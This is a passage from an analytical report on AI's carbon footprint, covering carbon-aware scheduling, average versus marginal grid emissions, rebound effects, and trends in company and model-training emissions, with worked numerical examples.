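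Requests to a running service are easier to move because they need no checkpoint. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues estimated that sending requests to cleaner grids within Europe could cut emissions by 63% if users accepted 17 milliseconds of extra network delay. Privacy laws can rule out some destinations, and requests can go only where the model is already available.

### Long jobs have little room to wait

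Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting*, used carbon data from 123 regions to calculate upper limits on the carbon that shifting jobs can save. They found that the practical savings were well below the ideal ones, that simple schedulers captured most of the practical savings, and that the benefit will shrink as grids become cleaner. A week-long job that could finish up to 24 hours late saved only about 3%.

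The saving is small because a long job can skip few of the hours in its window. A 168-hour job with 24 spare hours can avoid one hour in eight. If the dirtiest eighth of the hours are 25% above the window's average carbon intensity, skipping them makes the job's average only 3.6% lower than the window's. A two-hour job with the same spare time can avoid 24 hours of 26.

Scheduling can therefore cut a short job's emissions by a large percentage, but short jobs use little of the energy. In a record of Google's workload that Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues examined, 1% of the jobs used 90% of the resources. If emissions follow resource use, a scheduler that cuts the emissions of the other 99% by a third would lower the total by only about 3%.

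Delaying short jobs saves little carbon if their users won't wait long. *LiteCast* (2025), a study of carbon forecasting, replayed records from a computing cluster and let each job wait only as long as it had actually waited. The average carbon saving was 3.4%, and perfect forecasts would have added no more than about two percentage points.

Forecast error seems to be a smaller obstacle than deadlines. In tests on single jobs, LiteCast reached 97% of the best possible saving. A forecast can be wrong about the grams per kilowatt-hour and still be useful if it ranks the hours correctly, because the scheduler uses it to pick the cleanest hours.

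Some jobs can save carbon without finishing later. *Quantifying the Carbon Reduction of DAG Workloads* (2025) simulates jobs made of many dependent tasks, some of which can wait for hours with cleaner electricity, or run in a different order, without delaying the final result. With no extra time, carbon-aware schedules cut emissions by 25% on average when the machines were identical and 18% when they differed. This approach suits data preparation or a batch of separate experiments better than a single training run, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

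The largest training runs have the least flexibility. Their chips work in step, so the scheduler has to slow or pause thousands of GPUs together. A two-month run that used only the cleaner half of the hours would take four months. Finishing on time would require more than twice as many GPUs, because doubling the number of GPUs does not quite double the training speed.

### Machines left waiting

Pausing a job while the grid's electricity is carbon-intensive lowers a cluster's emissions only if the cluster's machines do less work during those hours. If another job starts at once on the freed GPU, the paused job emits less, but the GPU draws about as much power as before. A busy cluster therefore needs either spare machines or jobs that can wait while some machines sit idle.

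Shifting jobs adds embodied emissions only if the operator has to buy more GPUs to make it possible. In that case, at about 58 g per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the GPT-4 estimate in the previous section, a job that reserves a GPU for one waiting hour per working hour takes on an extra 58 g for each hour of work. The ResNet-50 job drew about 580 W, so its electricity would have to be about 100 g/kWh cleaner to make up for the waiting, and cleaner still to make up for the power that a waiting GPU draws with a program loaded. Operators also have a strong financial reason to keep accelerators busy in every hour, because an idle one earns nothing.

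The need for spare capacity grows when many users follow the same signal. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues simulated users who all chose the cleanest hours or regions, and found that peak demand at a data centre could rise about tenfold. They left out capacity limits to show how large the rush would be. In practice, most of those jobs would have to queue, and some would miss the clean hours. Data centres also pay for their peak power use, which can account for up to 40% of the monthly electricity bill.

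### Trials on working clusters

Recent field trials, aimed mainly at relieving strained grids, show that schedulers can closely control the power of GPU clusters. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Emerald AI, tested the company's software on 256 A100 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona. The software cut power by 25% for three hours during peaks in local demand, and every job stayed within the slowdown its users had agreed to.

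The software could cap GPU power, pause jobs or give them fewer GPUs. Capping power worked almost instantly and with little overhead, but at moderate power limits it slowed pretraining more than fine-tuning or inference. Colangelo and colleagues treated the energy for checkpoints as negligible because they expected such events to be rare. A scheduler that paused jobs every evening to reduce carbon emissions would use that energy far more often. The biggest job in the trial used 64 GPUs, so the trial did not test very large runs.

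Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran a similar trial in London on 96 newer Nvidia GPUs. In one experiment, the cluster followed a carbon signal that changed every five minutes, using less power when the grid was dirty and more when it was clean. They plotted the cluster's response but gave no figure for the carbon saved or the energy added.

Williams and colleagues also tested moving inference between two clusters of 80 H100 GPUs, in Virginia and Illinois. When they capped the Virginia GPUs at 375 W for three hours, a program that balances requests sent some of the work to Illinois, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users of the Virginia cluster waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first token. The trial was a response to strain on Virginia's grid, and they did not compare emissions at the two sites.

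Google also adjusts its electricity demand to relieve the grid. According to Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, its long-term contracts with American utilities now include one gigawatt of demand that it can reduce or shift on request by limiting or moving machine-learning work. During a winter storm in February 2026, it cut power use at an Oklahoma data centre when the local utility asked. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports that Google can't make such agreements everywhere.

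Moving work away from a demand peak can lower emissions if inefficient plants serve the peak, but it can raise them if coal supplies the extra electricity at the new time. A cut in peak power therefore does not show that carbon emissions fell.

### Average and marginal emissions

The results so far mostly use average carbon intensity, which covers every running plant. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions per unit change in demand, so it depends on the plants that respond when a job adds one more kilowatt-hour.

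Suppose a grid uses one mix of power plants at midday and another at night, and that solar and nuclear plants emit nothing. At midday, when clouds keep changing the solar output, only quick-starting but inefficient gas turbines can meet extra demand. At night, more efficient gas plants can meet it.

| | Midday | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and nuclear | 70% | 20% |
| Gas | 30%, at 600 g/kWh | 80%, at 400 g/kWh |
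| Average carbon intensity | 180 g/kWh | 320 g/kWh |
| Marginal carbon intensity | 600 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh |

A scheduler that uses average carbon intensity runs the job at midday, while one that uses marginal carbon intensity runs it at night. Moving a 100 kWh job from night to midday cuts its emissions from 32 to 18 kg based on average intensity. But the grid's actual emissions rise by 20 kg, because the increase from gas turbines at midday is larger than the decrease from gas plants at night.

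Average and marginal carbon intensity often conflict. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared hourly figures for both in 65 regions in 2022. The two tended to move in opposite directions over the day in 36 regions, and rose and fall closely together in only about one. Sukprasert and colleagues then scheduled one-hour jobs that could wait up to 24 hours. Scheduling by the average cut emissions by 18% when they also counted emissions by the average, and scheduling by the marginal figure cut them by 11% when they counted by the marginal figure. When they scheduled by one and counted by the other, emissions went up.

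Savings from moving jobs between regions were less sensitive to the choice between average and marginal emissions. They were about 87% with either measure when scheduling and counting used the same one, and smaller when they used different ones. The two measures can still rank individual pairs of regions differently. Ontario gets most of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, so its average emissions are almost always lower than California's. But those plants can't easily increase output at short notice, so gas plants may meet any large new demand. In California, extra demand can often use solar or wind power that the grid would otherwise waste, which makes marginal emissions very low at those times.

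### Which figure to use

The argument for the marginal figure is that it describes the effect of a decision. Moving a job from one hour to another does not change the output of a nuclear plant that runs at full power in both. *CATS* (2026), which describes a simulator for scheduling AI jobs, uses marginal figures for this reason and warns that averages can mislead a scheduler. In *Average vs. Marginal Emissions*, WattTime, which supplies marginal data, quotes a 2022 study by the economist Matthew Kotchen and colleagues that calls marginal rates critical for evaluating American policies that shift electricity use.

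The case against using marginal carbon intensity is mostly about measurement. Analysts can calculate average intensity from published generation data, but nobody can observe what the grid would have emitted without a particular job. They have to estimate marginal intensity with models, usually from past grid behaviour and market prices. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, point out that different models can give very different answers, with no true value to check them against. WattTime, which supplies marginal data, acknowledges that there is no direct measurement. Lavalley, in *The challenges of validating marginal signals*, also describes discrepancies between providers. He writes for Electricity Maps, which supplies average data and has stopped supplying marginal data, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute.

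Marginal carbon intensity is also harder to forecast than average carbon intensity. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compares two days in January 2023, a week apart. The average followed a similar pattern on both days, while the marginal figure differed sharply. In the scheduling experiments of *Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (2024), real forecasts were worse for marginal than for average intensity. This is probably because the average follows a daily pattern, while a marginal forecast has to predict which hours the grid will have spare power. LiteCast's good results with imperfect forecasts may therefore not carry over to scheduling by marginal intensity.

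A short-term marginal emissions figure also leaves out how the grid changes over the long term. In Virginia, a scheduler that follows this figure would move work to the night. If enough users did the same, planners might have to build more plants to meet the demand, and with no solar power available at night, these could well burn gas. Estimates of long-run marginal emissions are meant to include this effect, but Sukprasert and colleagues found that they were unavailable for most regions.

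For these reasons, the average suits reports of a company's emissions, since auditors can check it and current location-based rules require it. A marginal estimate is better for judging whether moving a job helped, but it is uncertain, and a small saving that appears under only one provider's model may not be real. If a shift lowers emissions by both measures, the choice between them matters much less.

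Wiesner and Kao propose that schedulers instead follow the amount of power the grid is about to waste. In their example, a coal plant can't reduce its output quickly, so it produces too much electricity between 3 and 8 in the morning. A signal based on the carbon intensity of the plant that responds to extra demand is high in those hours, which discourages use even though a job could run on the surplus without adding emissions. This is partly a fault in how providers estimate marginal intensity, because its true value is zero when extra demand only uses up a surplus.

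A measure of surplus power would also include the amount available. If a grid is about to waste 50 MWh in an hour, it can supply 50 MWh to extra jobs before another plant has to increase its output. A marginal emissions figure of zero does not include this limit, so many schedulers could respond to it at once and together demand several times the surplus. California's grid operator already publishes its wasted power for every hour, and Britain and Australia publish similar data, but many other grids do not.

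## From savings on one job to total emissions

The comparisons so far are of one job run in different ways, at different times or in different places. An operator's total emissions also depend on what happens to the machine a faster job no longer needs, and on how much more work people do once it costs less.

### The freed machine

Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 600 W when working and 100 W when idle, while the rest of the server draws a steady 1.2 kW. The server then draws 6 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. The 600 W figure is roughly what *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates for H100s generating text.

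A training job takes 100 hours and 600 kWh on this server. A new method halves the running time at the same power, so the job takes 50 hours and 300 kWh, a saving of 50%. The server's energy use over the original 100 hours depends on what it does in the remaining 50 hours.

| The freed 50 hours | Server's energy over 100 hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches the server off | 300 kWh | 50% |
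| Server stands idle | 400 kWh | 33% |
| Another job takes the server | 600 kWh | 0% |

Leaving a server idle saves only the difference between its working and idle power, here 4 kW. If another job uses the server instead, the operator gets more work done with the same electricity, so efficiency improves without reducing consumption.

If the second job would have run on another server anyway, there is still a saving, because that server can now idle for 50 hours, which saves 200 kWh, or stay off, which saves 300 kWh. The saving disappears only if the second job would not otherwise have run.

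When machines are in short supply, savings on one job are likely to lead to extra work, because someone else is usually waiting to use the machine. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 overview from the International Energy Agency, describes a scramble for chips, electricity and grid connections.

A method that lowers power without shortening the job frees no machine time for other jobs. If a slower clock cuts each GPU to 400 W on memory-limited work, the 100-hour job uses 440 kWh, a saving of 27%. This is less than the faster method's 50%, but it is more likely to reduce the operator's total energy use. However, if a site has run out of power capacity, the operator can use the freed 1.6 kW to run more machines.

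### The rebound effect

The second job may exist only because computing became cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. When work becomes cheaper, people do more of it, which cancels part or all of the expected saving. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) traces the idea to William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using fuel more economically increases total consumption.

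rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

At 100% rebound, added consumption cancels the whole saving, and above 100% total consumption rises, which is called the Jevons paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes direct rebound, where people use the more efficient system more, from indirect rebound, where they spend the freed time or money on something else that uses resources. Morand and colleagues also discuss producer rebound, where developers use the gain to build larger models.

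Direct rebound needs elastic demand as well as an efficiency gain, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). Elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of a task falls in step with its energy use, efficiency rises by a factor of *k* and the elasticity is ε, then

new energy ÷ old energy = k^(ε − 1)

Suppose efficiency rises fourfold. If demand doesn't respond to the lower price, energy use falls by 75%. With a price elasticity of 0.5, people do twice as much work and energy use falls by 50%, so rebound cancels a third of the saving. With an elasticity of 1, energy use doesn't change. With an elasticity of 1.5, people do eight times as much work and energy use doubles.

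The price of a task does not always fall in proportion to its energy use. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the price and accelerators most of the rest. A change that cuts electricity use by 75% without saving any accelerator time lowers the price by only 7.5%. Even with a demand elasticity of 1.5, work rises by 12% and total energy use still falls by 72%. A change that cuts accelerator time by 75% lowers both accelerator and electricity costs, which make up nearly the whole price, so rebound can cancel far more of its energy saving.

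Other costs can hold demand back too. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the Jevons analogy to companies that use AI to evaluate work, warns against treating the analogy as a law. Rebound in that setting depends on factors such as complementary costs and could be partial, with routine evaluations becoming abundant while high-stakes ones stay scarce.

### Telling rebound from ordinary growth

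A rise in energy use after an efficiency gain does not show that the gain caused it. Suppose a service uses 100 MWh to do 100 units of work in one year. The next year its efficiency doubles, and it uses 150 MWh to do 300 units. The size of the rebound depends on how much work the service would have done without the gain, and the table shows three possibilities.

| Work without the gain | Energy without the gain | Actual energy | Effect of the gain | Rebound |
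|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units | 300 MWh | 150 MWh | saves 150 MWh | 0% |
| 200 units | 200 MWh | 150 MWh | saves 50 MWh | 50% |
| 120 units | 120 MWh | 150 MWh | adds 30 MWh | 150% |

The service's records are identical in all three rows. The first column is what matters, and nobody can observe it directly.

A provider could run a trial to estimate direct rebound over weeks or months. It could offer the cheaper version to a random half of its customers and compare their use with the other half's, or release it in different regions on different dates. The trial would miss products that companies build later because computing became cheap, and larger models that developers train with the money they saved.

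Company reports also compare emissions with those in a hypothetical scenario. Brandt writes that more efficient hardware and software, together with clean energy purchases, avoided over 58 million tonnes of CO2e at Google in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. Google compares its emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) uses an "illustrative counterfactual scenario" that leaves out some of the company's reduction measures.

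If Google's scenario holds the workload at its 2025 level, it assumes zero rebound, as in the first row of the table. But the same work on less efficient machines would have needed far more chips and electricity, so Google would probably have done less of it. In that case, the efficiency part of the 58 million tonnes would be too high.

### The case for a plateau

The best-known optimistic argument comes from Google engineers. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, summarises a paper he wrote with nine colleagues, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They identify four practices whose benefits multiply. The last column gives their worked example, which starts from a 2017 Transformer on P100 GPUs in an average data centre, using electricity with the world's average carbon intensity.

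| Factor | Claimed reduction | Worked example, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Model: a design that needs less computation | 3 to 10 times | 4 times (Primer) |
| Machine: chips made for machine learning | 2 to 5 times | 14 times (TPU v4) |
| Mechanization: an efficient cloud data centre | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Map: a location with clean electricity | 5 to 10 times | 9 times (Oklahoma) |
| Energy (first three factors) | up to 100 times | 83 times |
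| Emissions (all four) | up to 1,000 times | 747 times |

The headline reductions of 100 times for energy and 1,000 times for emissions come from multiplying the upper ends of the ranges. Multiplying the lower ends gives 8.4 and 42, which are still large improvements.

*Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022, slides) also compares two large language models. Google's GLaM was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-3, released 18 months earlier, and had seven times as many parameters. GLaM used only 8% of its parameters for each token, so training it took a third of the energy that GPT-3 needed. Its emissions were 14 times lower than GPT-3's because Google also trained it in Oklahoma.

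The engineers also had evidence about total energy use. In April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of Google's energy use, although neural networks did 70 to 80% of the company's arithmetic operations. Across the world's data centres, energy use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while computing capacity rose by 550%. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) similarly estimates that workloads rose by 340% and energy use by 20 to 70%.

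They also argued that some alarming estimates were wrong. A 2019 study estimated the emissions of the automated search that found Evolved Transformer at 284 tonnes, but Google's own figure was 3.2 tonnes. The study assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google used, and assumed that the search trained full-size models when it used much smaller ones.

The engineers therefore predicted that the global carbon footprint of training would shrink if the four practices became widespread. The prediction covers only emissions from the electricity used in training. Patterson thought that manufacturing computing equipment was probably the bigger climate problem.

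Two weaknesses were visible from the start. First, a constant share of a growing total also grows, as Morand and colleagues point out about the Google figures. Second, two of the four factors can provide only limited savings. An operator already using a data centre with a PUE of 1.09 can save at most 8% more from better buildings, and one already using the cleanest grid cannot cut emissions further by switching grids.

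### Totals since 2022

Energy per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that focus on AI used 50% more. The agency expects the electricity use of all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

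If the tenfold fall applied to everything AI data centres do, a 50% rise in electricity use would mean 15 times as much work in a year. Large providers reported a threefold rise in users, so the rest of the increase would have to come from heavier use, more demanding tasks and training. Video generation, reasoning and multi-step "agentic" work can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

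Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Brandt reports that Google's operational emissions still fell by 2% by the market-based method, which means they fell by about 28% per kilowatt-hour. For electricity, the company's clean energy purchases had roughly the effect that the optimists predicted.

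But Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, largely because of new AI hardware, pushing up its total. Axios reports a total rise of 18%. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) reports 16%, perhaps because Google publishes footprints with different boundaries. Amazon's emissions rose by 18%, to 58% above their 2019 level.

Microsoft publishes enough detail to separate real growth from changes in accounting. The figures below come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). They cover financial years ending in June and give emissions in millions of tonnes.

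| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh | 10.8 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Electricity emissions, location-based | 4.3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Electricity emissions, market-based | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Equipment and buildings bought | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Total emissions (market-based) | 13.1 | 16.7 | 21.1 |

Microsoft's electricity use grew 3.4-fold in five years, but its location-based emissions grew only 2.8-fold because the grids it uses became about 19% cleaner. Its revenue doubled, so it used more electricity per dollar of sales.

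The tenfold jump in Microsoft's market-based emissions in 2025 is mostly an accounting effect. S&P Global (2026) attributes it partly to the company's decision to stop buying certificates from existing renewable plants. The jump accounts for more than half of the 27% rise in total emissions that year. Using location-based emissions instead, the total rose by 15% in 2025 and was 80% higher than in 2020.

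These totals can't be used to test the 2022 forecast directly, because they also include inference, ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, delivery vans. But if the electricity AI data centres used for training grew as fast as the rest of their electricity use in 2025, the carbon intensity of that electricity would have had to fall by a third in one year to keep training emissions level.

### Rising training energy and better chips

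Morand and colleagues estimated the energy used to train 234 of the 897 notable machine-learning systems in a database from the research group Epoch AI, leaving out those with too little information. For 131 of the 234, the developers had published the training time and the number of chips. For the other 103, Morand and colleagues estimated GPU-hours by dividing the training operations by 27% of the chip's peak speed, a ratio they fitted to models with both kinds of data. They then multiplied GPU-hours by rated power, added the energy used by the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead, and converted the total to emissions using the carbon intensity of electricity in the developer's country.

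Training energy rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025, with a fitted growth rate of about 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. The carbon footprint grew by about 39% a year. Release date accounts for only about a third of the variation among models, because developers kept publishing small models alongside the huge ones. Over the same period, the chips' peak operations per joule also rose exponentially, and models trained on more efficient chips tended to take more energy to train.

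In their simulation, footprints still grew even though carbon intensity fell by 25% a year from 2019. At 37% annual growth in energy use, carbon intensity has to fall by 27% a year to keep emissions level. The ninefold gain from moving to Oklahoma in the optimists' example would offset about seven years of such growth.

The estimates are rough, but most of the uncertainty does not affect the trend. If real jobs draw less than rated power by a similar proportion each year, the growth rate stays the same. Assuming 20% or 35% of peak speed instead of 27% changed the average footprint by +10% or −17%. The choice of models matters more. The database includes systems that advanced the state of the art or had wide influence, which favours large models, so the trend describes prominent models better than typical ones.

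Their measure of software efficiency is the weakest part of their analysis. They use training operations per parameter, which stayed level or rose, and conclude that better software mostly served larger models. But developers can raise that number by training on more data to get a better model. By this measure, a design that reached the same accuracy with fewer operations would count as progress only if developers did not use the savings to improve accuracy.

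Morand and colleagues say their results suggest a rebound effect. The correlation between chip efficiency and training energy is consistent with one, but both rose over time, as did investment, the supply of data and the number of users. They would therefore correlate even if neither caused the other. Developers who expected large models to pay off might have trained them on less efficient chips, using more of them. Causation could also run the other way, if demand for large training runs funded the development of better chips.

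Comparing models from the same year would remove the shared trend, but the richest developers tend to have both the newest chips and the largest models. A better test would compare what developers trained after some received new chips and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their plans, such as a delayed delivery.

Some rebound is still very likely among the largest runs. By their estimate, GPT-4 took 33 GWh to train. On chips 14 times less efficient, which is the gap between the P100 and the TPU v4 in Patterson's example, the same run would have taken about 460 GWh. OpenAI probably would not have trained the same model if it had needed that much energy. So their data show that efficiency gains have not been enough to lower the training energy of prominent models, but they don't show how large the rebound is.

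Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that technical efficiency does not guarantee a net reduction in emissions, because business incentives, regulation and social norms determine how companies use it. A company that profits from wider use has good reason to put the savings into more products.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, turn this into a set of tests for sustainability claims. They ask what the metric covers, where the boundary lies, whether the operator reinvests the saving in growth, whether the environmental burden moves elsewhere, and whether any binding rule limits the total. They applied the tests to reports from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix and found no commitment to cap demand. The companies do not claim that a plateau is coming. Gujral and colleagues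 put the burden of proof on those who want to build more data centres.

Their tests check whether the total falls, so they require no estimate of rebound. An efficiency gain can fail these tests and still have prevented a great deal of emissions, as in the first row of the three-case table, where energy rose by half but would otherwise have tripled. A team choosing between two training methods needs to know how much emissions each would prevent, while a government with an emissions target needs to know whether the total falls.

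### New methods that add work

Some of the growth comes from methods that do more computation on purpose. Morrison and colleagues measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 32-billion-parameter instruction model and Think model share a base model, but Think also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The stages after the base model used 5,659 kWh for the instruction model and 98,464 kWh for Think, 17 times as much. Think took only 13.5 times as many GPU-hours, so its GPUs drew more power on average.

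Most of the extra energy went into generating trial answers during reinforcement learning. Think's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in its separate training stages. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it.

The factor of 17 applies only to the extra training, which is a small part of the total. Training the shared base took 1,514,671 kWh. Think's extra training added 6.5% to that, and the instruction model's added 0.4%. Experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings took 82% of the project's GPU-hours, compared with about half in the group's earlier study of simpler models. If a new method cut the GPU-hours of the final runs by 30% and the team changed nothing else, the project's total GPU-hours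 would fall by only about 5%.

Reasoning models also use more energy per question because they write more. If a model takes 10,000 tokens to answer a question that an earlier model answered in 500, each answer uses twice as much energy even if energy per token falls tenfold.
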